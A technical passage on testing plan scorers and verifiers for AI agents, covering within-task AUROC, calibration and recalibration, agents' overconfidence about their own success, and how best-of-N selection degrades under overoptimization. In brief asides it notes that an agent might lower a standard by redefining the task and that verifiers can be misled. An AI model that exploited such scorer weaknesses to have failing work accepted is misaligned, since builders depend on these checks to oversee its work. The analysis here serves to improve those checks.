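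Despite this result, pooled AUROC isn't a good test of ranking. In their main tests, Shum and colleagues pool 32 runs of each of 500 bugs to calculate AUROC, so at most one pair in 500 compares attempts at the same bug. If they calculated the difference of 0.095 in the same way, it could come almost entirely from recognising easy bugs. They also trained verifiers on different mixes of successful and failed runs. For one agent, a verifier with an AUROC of 0.755 picked successful repairs for 71.0% of the bugs, while another with 0.742 did so for 71.8%. The difference is only four bugs and may be due to chance, but the higher pooled AUROC didn't lead to better choices.

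### Near-ties, and evidence in place of scores

Even a correct ranking may be fragile if the scores are very close. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined an existing scoring method on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. They used 180 runs, five for each of 36 tasks with both passing and failing runs. The method gave 139 of the runs a score between 0.45 and 0.55. The median gap between the best two scores for a task was 0.049, and for 14 of the 36 tasks it was below 0.02.

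A narrow range of scores may be harmless, because stretching the scores wouldn't change their order. Some of the bunching may also come from comparing runs in pairs. Small gaps are a problem if rescoring the same run would change its score by more than the gap, because the winner then depends on chance. A builder can check this by scoring every plan twice and counting how often the winner changes.

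Sun, Chen and colleagues propose collecting evidence about each run instead of giving it a score. Their system works as follows:

1. One language model lists the claims that the run makes, and how they depend on each other.
2. Another lists what the task requires. It doesn't see the run, so the agent can't lower the standard by redefining the task.
3. A critic looks for missing requirements and for ones so strict that a correct result would fail.
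4. For each requirement, one model proposes a check, another carries it out in a copy of the final environment, and a third reviews the evidence.
5. A fixed program combines the evidence into one of five verdicts, from "verified" to "refuted". A check that couldn't run never counts as a pass.

The agent then takes the run with the best verdict. On the 36 tasks, this method got credit for 30, compared with 24 for the scoring method using the same language model. The best published version of the scoring method, which uses another model, got about 28. With so few tasks, that difference of about two could easily be due to chance.

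The counting rule also favours the new method. It gives credit for a task if any of the runs tied for first place passed, but a real agent has to submit just one. Ties are likely to be more common with only five possible verdicts than with decimal scores. A useless system that gave all five runs the same verdict would get 36 out of 36. AUROC avoids this problem by giving ties half a point, and a builder who tests the choice of winner can avoid it by breaking ties at random.

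The new method may also do better because its checks have access to the final environment, while the scoring method uses only the record of the run. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from replacing scores with verdicts.

The six tasks without credit show how checking with evidence can fail. In two, the system accepted a failed run after checking it against files that the agent had produced. In two others, it read a requirement too literally and rejected the only run that had passed. One of these runs had imported a standard Python module that the task didn't mention. In the last two, the system couldn't carry out the decisive checks. One check needed an image model that wouldn't run in the system's isolated test environment. Checking takes tens of minutes per run, while the scoring method takes seconds per comparison.

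The stored evidence makes errors easier to find, including errors in the labels. One run had passed the benchmark's tests for a program that calculates properties of matrices. After trying 4,083 inputs, the system found one where the program's answer broke the condition stated in the task. When a score conflicts with a test result, a builder should check a few cases by hand before concluding that the scorer is wrong.

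Sun, Chen and colleagues also let agents use the system while working on Terminal-Bench tasks, and the number solved rose from 63 to 73 out of 87. This shows that detailed feedback can help an agent correct its work, but it doesn't show that the system is good at choosing among plans.

Most of these checks need a finished run, so the agent can't apply them directly to plan B. But it could still list the task's requirements without looking at any plan, then check the facts each plan relies on, such as whether the archive has 200 GB free and whether the old-logs folder contains anything else. A full archive would be a reason to reject plan B that the owner can verify, unlike a drop in its score from 0.51 to 0.49.

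### A test for a plan score

These studies suggest the following procedure for testing a plan score:

1. Choose tasks like those the agent will face, and have it draft several plans for each in the usual way.
2. Score all the plans before running any. Then run every plan in its own fresh copy of the environment, including plans that the agent would normally reject.
3. Use the tasks with both successes and failures to test the ranking, and report how many there are. Keep the others for testing a gate.
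4. Calculate AUROC separately for each of these tasks, giving half a point for ties, and average the results. Also report how often the top-scored plan succeeds, how often a randomly chosen one does, and how often at least one plan works.
5. Repeat the calculation using plan length as the score, then using the order in which the agent drafted the plans. If the scorer is a judge that compares two plans, run each comparison in both orders. For scores given during a run, compare only steps with the same number.
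6. Calculate a confidence interval by resampling tasks. Draw the same number of tasks at random, allowing repeats, recalculate the average AUROC, and do this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. To compare two scorers, use the same draws for both and calculate the interval for the difference.

If length alone ranks the plans as well as the scorer does, the scorer may have learned little else. The builder can then compare only plans of similar length to see whether the scorer still ranks good plans above bad ones.

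Resampling individual plans or steps would make the interval too narrow, because plans for the same task have a lot in common. Ten plans for one server provide much less information than ten plans for ten servers. Hathidara points out this problem with the intervals from the recorded runs, which treat steps from the same run as independent.

The precision of the result depends largely on the number of mixed tasks, where some plans succeed and others fail. If each of n plans succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that a task is mixed is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a hard task where p is 0.1, this is 41% with five plans and 65% with ten. In Hathidara's test of the untrained agent, 20 mixed tasks out of 128 gave a within-task AUROC of 0.606, with an interval from 0.515 to 0.696. Halving the width of that interval would take about 80 mixed tasks, or roughly 500 tasks in total if the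 same share were mixed.

A builder can reduce the number of runs the ranking test needs by choosing tasks that the agent has sometimes solved and sometimes failed. But the success rates on those tasks will not show how often the agent succeeds in everyday use.

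## Checking the stated numbers against observed outcomes

The operator of a gate needs to know how often plans with a given score succeed. Checking this requires outcomes for plans from the agent's ordinary mix of work, including easy and hopeless tasks, and for plans that the gate would normally block.

### The check, step by step

The builder records each plan's score before the run and its outcome afterwards, then groups plans with similar scores. For each group, the builder compares the average score with the share of plans that succeeded. Suppose a scorer for server maintenance only ever gives two scores, 0.9 and 0.5, and the builder has 100 finished plans with each:

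| Score | Plans | Succeeded | Observed frequency | 95% interval | Gap (score minus frequency) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.60–0.78 | +0.20 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.31–0.50 | +0.10 |

A positive gap means that the score is too high. The ECE averages the gaps, ignoring their signs and weighting each group by its share of the plans:

ECE = ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0.10 = 0.15

The intervals show how much of each gap could be luck. The score of 0.9 is clearly too high, because the top of its group's interval is only 0.78. The evidence against 0.5 is much weaker, because that group's interval almost reaches 0.5. If the top group had only ten plans and seven succeeded, its interval would run from 0.40 to 0.89, and the builder couldn't tell whether 0.9 was far too high or nearly right.

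These intervals treat the plans as independent. If some plans are drafts for the same task, the builder should resample whole tasks, as for within-task AUROC.

The builder then repeats the comparison for each domain, for short and long plans, and for each stage of the run at which the agent gives a score. The plans the agent chose need a separate check, because picking the plan with the highest score favours plans whose scores are too high.

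### Grouping and sample size

Most scorers produce many different values, so the builder must choose how to group them. A common choice is ten groups of equal width, which puts every plan scored between 0.8 and 0.9 together. Suppose half the plans in that group score 0.81 and succeed 91% of the time, while the other half score 0.89 and succeed 79% of the time. The group's average score and success rate are both 0.85, so there is no gap between them, although every score in the group is wrong by ten points.

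Narrower groups would reveal this error, but they contain fewer plans, so chance also creates gaps between the stated and observed numbers. If each plan has a true 50% chance of success, the observed success rate differs from 50% by about 12 percentage points on average in a group of ten, and by about 4 in a group of 100. The ECE uses the absolute size of each gap, so these gaps don't cancel out. A perfectly calibrated scorer therefore gets an ECE above zero, and that ECE tends to be higher when there are fewer plans.

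Lin and colleagues point out that the choice of groups can change which of two scorers looks better calibrated. A builder should therefore compare scorers on the same plans and groups, then repeat the comparison with other groupings, such as ten groups with equal numbers of plans, to see whether the result holds.

### What the Brier score adds

The Brier score is computed without grouping the plans. It is the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. In the table, each of the 70 successes scored 0.9 contributes 0.01, each of the 30 failures scored 0.9 contributes 0.81, and each of the 100 plans scored 0.5 contributes 0.25. The total is 50, so the Brier score is 50/200, or 0.25.

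It also splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − separation + base rate term

- The calibration error is the average squared gap, ½ × 0.20² + ½ × 0.10² = 0.025.
- The separation measures how far each group's success rate is from the overall rate of 0.55. Here it is ½ × 0.15² + ½ × 0.15² = 0.0225.
- The base rate term is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. It depends on how often the plans succeed, whatever the scorer does.

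Together they give 0.025 − 0.0225 + 0.2475 = 0.25. The split is exact here because all plans in a group have the same score.

The base rate term is the Brier score of a forecaster that gives every plan 0.55. At 0.2475, it is slightly better than this scorer's 0.25, even though giving every plan the same number does nothing to separate good plans from bad ones. This scorer does separate them, since its 0.9 plans succeed much more often than its 0.5 plans, but its poor calibration worsens its Brier score by more than the separation improves it. A Brier score is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate term.

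### Recalibrating the score

Replacing 0.9 with 0.7 and 0.5 with 0.4 removes the calibration error and lowers the Brier score to 0.225. The ranking doesn't change, so the AUROC stays at 0.65.

When a scorer gives many values, the builder has to fit a curve. Logistic recalibration, also called Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b. One common version is

new score = σ(a × ln(s / (1 − s)) + b)

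Here s is the old score, and σ again keeps the result between 0 and 1. Lowering a pulls the scores closer together, and lowering b moves them all down. For the table, a = 0.57 and b = −0.405 give exactly 0.7 and 0.4. In the first example, this curve changes the scores of plans A, B and C from 0.55, 0.80 and 0.70 to 0.43, 0.60 and 0.52. Plan B still comes first, but a gate with a limit of 0.75 would now refer it to a person instead of running it.

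Isotonic regression, which TrustBench uses for its confidence curves, assumes only that the chance of success never falls as the score rises. It goes through the plans in order of score. Where a higher score has a lower success rate, it merges the neighbouring scores and gives them their joint rate, repeating this until no reversals remain. If plans scored 0.8 succeed 75% of the time and an equal number scored 0.9 succeed 65% of the time, both scores become 0.70. The curve can take any rising shape, but with few plans it also fits noise in the data. A builder who doesn't want merged scores to tie can rank plans by the original score and use the calibrated one only for the gate.

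Temperature scaling is simpler because it adjusts only a. Zhang and colleagues applied it to token probabilities from an agent's last step. It reduced ECE from 0.424 to 0.139 on the science questions in GPQA, but only from 0.686 to 0.436 on the much harder HLE questions. This is probably because an agent that rarely succeeds needs all its scores lowered, and with b fixed at zero, scores of 0.5 or higher can't fall below 0.5.

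Recalibration can start with a modest number of outcomes. Lin and colleagues fitted isotonic curves to an agent's stated confidence on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require looking up several articles. The fitted scores were better calibrated than the raw ones in about three-quarters of trials with 25 labelled runs, and in almost all trials with 200. More labels never raised the AUROC above that of the raw scores.

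The interval for the recalibrated error should also account for uncertainty about the curve. When Lin and colleagues resampled only the finished predictions, the interval was 0.018–0.076. When they also refitted the curve for each resample, it widened to 0.017–0.133.

Applying the same increasing curve to every plan's score can't reorder the plans, except by creating ties, so it can't correct scores that rank plan B above a better plan C. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tested four code models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on single programs, not agent plans. Recalibration brought the stated probabilities much closer to the observed pass rates, but the new scores predicted success hardly better than the overall pass rate did. The raw signals were already weak. Of the 17 measured while or after the models wrote their programs,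 the best for each model and benchmark had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.70.

### Errors that cancel in the average

A curve can fit all the plans together and still be wrong for every kind of plan. Suppose half the plans in each row of the first table are short and half are long:

| Plans | Old score | Succeeded | Score from one curve | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.9 | 45 of 50 (0.90) | 0.7 | −0.20 |
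| Short | 0.5 | 30 of 50 (0.60) | 0.4 | −0.20 |
| Long | 0.9 | 25 of 50 (0.50) | 0.7 | +0.20 |
| Long | 0.5 | 10 of 50 (0.20) | 0.4 | +0.20 |

The ECE over all 200 plans is now zero, yet every row is off by 20 points. The curve has made the scores of some short plans less accurate, since their original score of 0.9 was correct. A gate that runs plans above 0.65 would run long plans that fail half the time.

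Fitting a separate curve for each length gives scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 and lowers the Brier score from 0.225 to 0.185. It can also change the ranking, because a plan's length adds information that the old score lacked. A short plan that used to score 0.5 now scores 0.6, ahead of a long plan that fell from 0.9 to 0.5. But each curve is fitted to only half the data.

The builder should use the length of the written plan, because the length of the run isn't known in advance and may reveal the outcome. In one of Lin and colleagues' tests, 77% of the runs that finished in three steps succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached the six-step limit.

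Checking many kinds of plan also makes it likely that one will look bad by chance. Lin and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated forecaster and calculated its ECE separately for each step of the run. The worst step's ECE was typically 2.2 times the pooled ECE, and a ratio of five was still within the normal range. A builder can run the same simulation to see whether a bad result is unusual. Reporting each gap with its sign also helps, because it shows whether scores are too high or too low and requires fewer plans than calculating an ECE for each group.

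### Agents' forecasts of their own success

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* applies these measures to three models working on 100 software tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro. The tasks require changes averaging 107 lines across four files. One copy of a model attempted each task, and another copy estimated the chance of success. Before the attempt, the estimating copy could read the task and the existing code but not run anything. Afterwards, it could also read the finished patch.

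| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the task | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average forecast after the task | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| The same, when asked to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the task | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the task | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Brier score when asked to look for bugs | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
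| Brier score of always stating the actual rate | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Looking for bugs gave the best Brier score for every model, but always predicting the model's success rate would have scored better. That rate can be calculated from past outcomes without asking the model for a probability.

The forecasts made before the task separated successes from failures slightly better than the ordinary reviews made afterwards, even though the reviewer had more information. This held for all three models, but the differences could easily be due to chance. For GPT, the AUROC interval was 0.50 to 0.75 before the task and 0.46 to 0.70 after it.

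A possible reason is that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The forecast beforehand was a 45% chance of success, because the agent might not know the exact name of an internal setting. After reading a reasonable-looking patch, the reviewer put the chance at 82%, but the patch failed. The text of plan B could reassure a reviewer in the same way. However, each model made only one attempt per task, so these AUROCs don't test whether a model can choose between plans A, B and C.

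Asking the reviewer to look for bugs lowered GPT's forecasts by about the same amount for patches that worked (11 points) and patches that failed (12 points). A recalibration curve can make a similar reduction without another review. Logistic recalibration of GPT's ordinary forecasts reached an ECE of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. But the 0.01 was probably measured on the same 100 tasks used to fit the curve. On 100 new tasks, even a forecaster who correctly gave every task a 35% chance of success would typically have an ECE of about 0.04.

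For the other two models, the bug search lowered forecasts more when the patch failed than when it succeeded. The drops were 18 and 5 points for Gemini, and 16 and 8 points for Claude. A curve can't do this, because it has no information about which patches have bugs. With so few successful patches, though, neither difference was statistically significant.

Claude's average forecast of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a run, which was far too high, to 17% at three-quarters, which was too low. It fell by 46 points in runs that succeeded and 38 in runs that failed, so the drop did not indicate that a run was failing. A correction curve fitted to the early forecasts would lower the late ones further, even though they are already too low.

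*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same overconfidence with three ways of prompting for confidence. It concludes that the numbers can help rank cases but need recalibration before anyone treats them as probabilities. It suggests that agents tend to justify actions they have already committed to, but that can't fully explain the overconfidence, because the forecasts in the table were also too high before the agent had done anything. A model's preference for its own work doesn't explain it either. In a smaller test with 25 patches from each model, Gemini gave GPT's patches an average of 91% and its own 72%.

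*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) provides independent evidence from larger samples. Every model tested overestimated its success on 1,140 short programming tasks. The researchers also had ten models update their forecasts after every tool call on 500 software repairs. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell in the other study, perhaps because a separate copy reviewed the work there, whereas the agents here judged their own progress.

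Barkan and colleagues tested whether models estimate their chances of success better when they can see their own record. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, with $1 earned for a success and $1 lost for a failure, and chose tasks so that the model could solve about half of them. By the ninth contract, the model could see its earlier attempts and their results, but every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, which made it profitable. The record improved its decisions much more than its stated probabilities, so a gate that uses those probabilities would still need a recalibration curve.

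### Calibration at different stages of a run

Lin and colleagues propose the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE) as a measure for forecasts that an agent updates as it works. The agent states its chance of eventual success at several checkpoints, such as after every step. The builder pairs each forecast with the final outcome of its run, groups all the pairs by forecast, and calculates the ECE as usual.

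Of the four models tested, two answered 300 HotpotQA questions in up to six steps each, and two did household tasks in ALFWorld in up to 50 steps each. "Early" means the first two steps on HotpotQA and the first ten in ALFWorld. "Late" means step four onwards on HotpotQA and the last ten steps in ALFWorld.

| Model and task | Runs | Success rate | TC-ECE | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
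| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 300 | 66% | 0.125 | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 300 | 72% | 0.248 | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 512 | 51% | 0.209 | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 416 | 32% | 0.650 | +0.30 | +0.83 |

All four models were overconfident late in the run, when a warning would be most urgent. Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 checkpoints. The two Qwen models' forecasts start too low and end too high, which the pooled TC-ECE doesn't show.

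Overconfidence late in a run arises partly because easy runs have already finished. Qwen2.5-32B's average forecast of success on HotpotQA fell from 84% at step three to 45% at step six, but only 13% of the runs that reached step six succeeded.

Fitting one isotonic curve to all the steps reduced Qwen2.5-32B's TC-ECE from 0.125 to 0.028, but the gap at step six grew from 0.32 to 0.41. This happened for the same reason that one curve failed on short and long plans together. The builder needs a separate curve for each stage or a model that takes the step number into account.

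Lin and colleagues also compared the forecasts with a baseline that uses only the number of steps taken so far. Stated confidence didn't consistently beat this baseline. In ALFWorld, the step count had an AUROC of 0.76 for Qwen and 0.77 for Llama, compared with 0.53 and 0.29 for stated confidence. On HotpotQA, stated confidence was slightly better for Qwen (0.59 against 0.56), though the difference may be due to chance. It was clearly better for Gemini, whose runs were so short that the step count was no better than guessing.

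Llama's AUROC of 0.29 means that higher confidence usually went with failure. An isotonic curve can't reverse that order, so it gave almost every checkpoint the same forecast, about 11%. That forecast is below Llama's success rate of 32% because failed runs take more steps and contribute more checkpoints. The TC-ECE fell below 0.001, the lowest of any method tested on Llama's runs, although the new forecasts couldn't be used to separate successful runs from failed ones.

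A builder has to score plan B before the run, so the early gaps are the closest to what they would face. These gaps were negative for both Qwen models and positive for Gemini and Llama, so a builder can't assume that raw scores are too high and correct them by subtracting.

### When the model or the tasks change

A recalibration curve describes how one agent performed on one mix of tasks, and it can be badly wrong on a different mix. In Rathnasuriya and Yang's tests, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B passed 71% of the problems in HumanEval+ and 8% of those in BigCodeBench, which rely more on software libraries. If recalibrated scores contain little information beyond the overall pass rate, a curve fitted on HumanEval+ would give BigCodeBench programs about a 70% chance of passing, although only 8% of them pass.

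A more accurate model can also be worse calibrated. Gemini answered more HotpotQA questions correctly than Qwen2.5-32B, but its TC-ECE was twice as high. Its early forecasts were also wrong in the opposite direction, so a curve that corrected Qwen's forecasts could make Gemini's worse. A builder who upgrades the agent's model therefore has to repeat the calibration check, even if the success rate rises.

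The builder may not have to start again if only the success rate has changed. Suppose the server plans move to a harder set of machines and the success rate falls from 55% to 25%. If successful and failed plans each get the same spread of scores as before, the builder can keep a and change only b. The recalibrated scores of 0.7 and 0.4 then become 0.39 and 0.15. This correction needs only an estimate of the new success rate, which takes fewer runs than fitting a whole curve. It won't work if the new machines cause failures that the scorer doesn't recognise, because failed plans will then get higher scores than they used to. To check for this, the builder has to group the new plans by score and compare the scores with the outcomes again.

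## Choosing the highest score: why the winner disappoints and more candidates can hurt

In best-of-N selection, an agent runs only the plan with the highest score. A plan can win because it is good or because the scorer has overrated it. Winning scores therefore tend to be too high, even when the scores of all the plans are right on average.

Suppose an agent drafts ten plans, each with a true value of 0.60, meaning it would succeed 60% of the time. The scorer is right on average, and its errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10. But the highest of ten draws from a bell curve averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score averages about 0.75. The top score would average 0.68 with three plans and 0.85 with a hundred, but the chosen plan would still succeed 60% of the time.

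Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It doesn't depend on the bell curve. The top score for a task is always at least as high as the score of the truly best plan, which is right on average. So the top score averages at least the best plan's true value, and the chosen plan can't be worth more than the best plan. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same bias from Jensen's inequality, a general rule about averages, and relates it to overfitting in machine learning.

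The disappointment is smaller when one plan is clearly better than the others, because that plan usually gets the highest score by being better rather than through error in the scores. Smith and Winkler (2007) found an error in their simulation and replaced some of their original figures in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, but this pattern remained.

In the ten-plan example, the agent loses nothing by picking the highest score, since all the plans are equally good. But if a gate runs only plans that score above 0.75, any one of these plans has a 7% chance of passing, while the winner of ten has about a 50% chance. Asking for more drafts therefore makes the gate much looser.

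### Correcting the winner's score

Smith and Winkler propose Bayesian methods to adjust the estimates. In the simplest version, the builder moves each score towards the average for plans of its kind:

adjusted score = m + (s − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here s is the score, m is the average true value, τ is the standard deviation of the true values, and σ is the standard deviation of the scorer's errors. If m is 0.60 and both τ and σ are 0.10, a score of 0.80 becomes 0.70. In the ten-plan example the true values don't vary, so τ is 0 and every score becomes 0.60, the true value of every plan.

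This adjustment keeps the plans in the same order if σ is the same for all, but otherwise it can change the winner. With the same m and τ, a plan with a score of 0.80 and a σ of 0.20 drops to 0.64, while one with a score of 0.75 and a σ of 0.05 drops only to 0.72. The builder has to estimate m, τ and σ from past outcomes. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that the best correction for estimating the winner's value may differ from the best one for limiting regret, which is how far the chosen option falls short of the best available.

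Another correction is to score the winner again and use only the new score in the gate. If the second score's errors are independent of the first's, it averages 0.60 in the ten-plan example. But rescoring removes only random error. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case where the model is accurate, stable and calibrated, and where choosing and evaluating use separate data. The recommended option still looks about as good as the true best but is worth nothing, because the model works well on typical options and badly on the ones the optimiser picks. Similarly, a plan scorer that always overrates deletion commands would make the same mistake both times.

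### A calibrated score can be wrong about winners

Calibration describes all the plans an agent drafts, but the agent runs only the highest-scoring plan for each task. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. On easy tasks, 80% of plans score 0.80, and 90% of those succeed. On hard tasks, 20% of plans score 0.80, and 40% of those succeed. All other plans score lower. If the agent drafts 100 plans for easy tasks and 100 for hard ones, 100 of the 200 will score 0.80, and 72 + 8 = 80 of those will succeed, which matches the score.

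The agent now drafts several plans per task and picks one that scores 0.80 if there is one. With five drafts, it finds such a plan on almost every easy task and on 67% of hard ones (1 − 0.8⁵).

| Candidates per task | Hard tasks' share of winners scored 0.80 | Success rate of those winners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 27% | 76% |
| 5 | 40% | 70% |
| Very many | 50% | 65% |

A plan scored 0.80 still succeeds 90% of the time on an easy task and 40% on a hard one, so the agent isn't choosing worse plans. But with more drafts, more hard tasks produce a plan that scores 0.80, which lowers the average success rate of plans with that score.

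A builder can correct this by fitting the recalibration curve only to winners, each chosen from as many candidates as the agent will use. This takes more tasks, because each task supplies only one winner, and the builder has to refit the curve if the number of candidates changes.

### How the success rate depends on N

More candidates can also make the choice itself worse. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows exactly when this happens, using a formula it credits to earlier work.

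Let u be a plan's rank among all the plans the agent might draft for the task, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. A plan with u = 0.9 outscores 90% of them. Let Q(u) be the success rate of plans at that rank. If the agent drafts N plans independently, each has probability u of ranking below u, so all of them do with probability uᴺ. The winner's rank therefore has density N·uᴺ⁻¹, the derivative of uᴺ. Averaging Q over this density gives the success rate of the chosen plan:

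V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u)·N·uᴺ⁻¹ du

For N = 1 the density is flat, and V(1) is the success rate of a random plan. As N grows, the density puts more weight on the highest ranks.

Take an invented scorer for which plans in the lower half succeed 50% of the time and those in the upper half 70%, except for the top 1%, which succeed only 20% of the time. These could be plans that look perfect because they leave out every difficulty. The integral then becomes

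V(N) = 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.99ᴺ − 0.2 × 0.5ᴺ

| N | Winners from the top 1% | V(N) | V(N) if the top 1% also succeeded 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.595 | 0.600 |
| 5 | 5% | 0.669 | 0.694 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.626 | 0.700 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.463 | 0.700 |

The agent does best with five candidates. With 24 or more, it would do better to pick a plan at random. The within-task AUROC barely shows this fault, at 0.59 for this scorer and 0.60 for the one without the bad top 1%. AUROC averages over all pairs, so the top 1% has little effect on it, even though best-of-64 selection picks a plan from there nearly half the time.

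V(N) depends only on the order of the scores, so a recalibration curve that keeps the order can't change it.

The value of one more candidate also has an exact formula:

V(N + 1) − V(N) = ∫ uᴺ(1 − u) dQ(u)

An extra candidate matters only if it beats the current winner. The factor uᴺ(1 − u) is the chance that the current winner ranks below u and the new plan ranks above it, and dQ(u) is the change in success rate at that point. In the example, Q rises by 0.2 at rank 0.5 and falls by 0.5 at rank 0.99, so the gain from adding a candidate to the first N is 0.1 × 0.5ᴺ − 0.005 × 0.99ᴺ. The fifth candidate raises the success rate by 0.0015 and the sixth lowers it by 0.0016. Each term in the integral has the same sign as the change in Q, so more candidates can lower the success rate only if Q falls somewhere. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V(N) does too, and the builder can stop at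 the first candidate that doesn't help.

A builder can estimate V(N) for many values of N from one set of runs. If the agent drafts K plans for a task and runs them all, the plan with the j-th lowest score has the highest score in a random draw of N plans with probability C(j − 1, N − 1) / C(K, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting each plan's outcome by this probability and adding the results gives the task's success rate for any N up to K, and averaging over tasks gives the estimate of V(N). These estimates can't be reliably extended to larger N. Gui and colleagues prove that for any curve measured up to K, there is another that is almost the same up to K but later falls back to the success rate of a random plan.

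### Which scoring errors cause the fall

A very high score can come from a good plan or from a large error. Which is more likely depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Suppose good plans have a value of 1, bad plans have a value of 0, and half the plans are good. A score of 5 then requires an error of 4 on a good plan or 5 on a bad one. The table shows, for four kinds of error, the chance that a plan with a given score is good.

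| Score | Gaussian, SD 1 | Laplace, scale 1 | Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | Gaussian, SD 1 on good plans and 1.5 on bad ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| 10 | above 0.999 | 0.73 | 0.60 | almost 0 |

With Gaussian errors, each extra unit of error cuts the probability by a larger factor, so an error of 5 is far rarer than an error of 4. More candidates always help, though the gains become very small. With Laplace errors, the factor stays the same, here about 2.7. A score of 10 is then no stronger evidence of a good plan than a score of 3, and the success rate levels off at 73%.

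Student's t has heavy tails, so very large errors are not much rarer than large ones (an error of 10 is almost as likely as an error of 9). An extreme score is therefore weak evidence of a plan's quality. As N grows, the success rate rises at first and then falls back to that of a random plan. Gui and colleagues calculate that the best N for this column is 11.

The last column shows the most dangerous case, where the errors are Gaussian but vary more on bad plans. The highest scores then go almost entirely to bad plans, and the success rate ends far below that of a random choice. Something similar could happen if a scorer judges careful plans consistently but gives reckless ones anything from very low to very high scores.

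Gui and colleagues checked these predictions in simulations with up to 512 candidates. A more accurate scorer delayed the decline in the winner's true value but didn't prevent it. With very heavy tails, raising the correlation between score and true value from 0.5 to 0.95 raised the best N from 12 to 32. When errors were larger on bad candidates, one scorer ranked 83% of pairs correctly, but its choices still got worse as N grew.

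Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate where the last kind of failure begins. If good plans have a mean score μ_g and a standard deviation σ_g, and bad plans have a lower mean μ_b and a larger standard deviation σ_b, the best-scoring bad plan catches up with the best-scoring good one at about

N* = exp( (μ_g − μ_b)² / (2(σ_b − σ_g)²) )

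For the last column, the formula gives e², or about 7. If the standard deviation on bad plans were 1.25 instead of 1.5, it would give about 3,000, so a small difference in spread can decide whether the problem ever occurs in use. The formula roughly estimates the N at which the two kinds of plan draw level, and the best N may be somewhat different.

Yano and colleagues also turn it into a stopping rule that requires no outcomes. The rule fits two bell curves to the candidates' scores, treats the candidates under the higher-scoring curve as correct, and stops drafting near N*. This assumes that good candidates form the higher group, which a builder can't check without outcomes. If the scorer gives bad plans higher scores, the rule will label them as good.

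### What happens with real scorers

Researchers have known about this problem for some time. They call it overoptimization, and it is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. Gui and colleagues cite Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) for the finding that optimising a proxy can raise the predicted reward while the true result gets worse. They also cite *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), in which Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso analyse heavy-tailed errors. According to its subtitle, the problem remains for such errors even with a common training safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour.

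Gui and colleagues then tested how common the fall is across 65 pairs, matching each of 13 reward models (the verifiers defined earlier) with each of five sets of single-answer tasks. The tasks cover mathematics, science, general knowledge, following instructions and short Python programs. Four language models, including Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, had written a total of 32 answers to each question.

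In six pairs, all on the Python programs, the highest-scoring eighth of the answers was worse than the average answer. In four of them, a single random program was better than the winner of any larger group. The largest loss was 17 percentage points at N = 32, for the reward model InternLM2-7B. Only Eurus-RM-7B clearly rose and then fell, peaking at two candidates and losing 6 points by 32. One of the six reward models has 340 billion parameters, so large models can have this problem too.

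A builder could have found these six with ordinary rank accuracy. They put between 39% and 54% of pairs of candidates in the right order, so most were no better than guessing. The success rate of the top eighth predicted where fewer candidates would help with an AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.972 for ordinary rank accuracy, a difference that could be due to chance. The simulations show that a scorer can rank well overall and still fail among the highest-scoring candidates, but none of these 65 pairs is a clear example.

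The wrong programs that scored highest were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and slightly more likely to run without syntax errors, but less likely to contain examples or tests. The result also depended on which model wrote the programs. With Eurus-RM-7B as the scorer, the top eighth beat the average by 13 points on programs by Llama 3 8B but trailed it by 13 points on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. An operator who changes the agent's model therefore has to test the scorer's top choices again.

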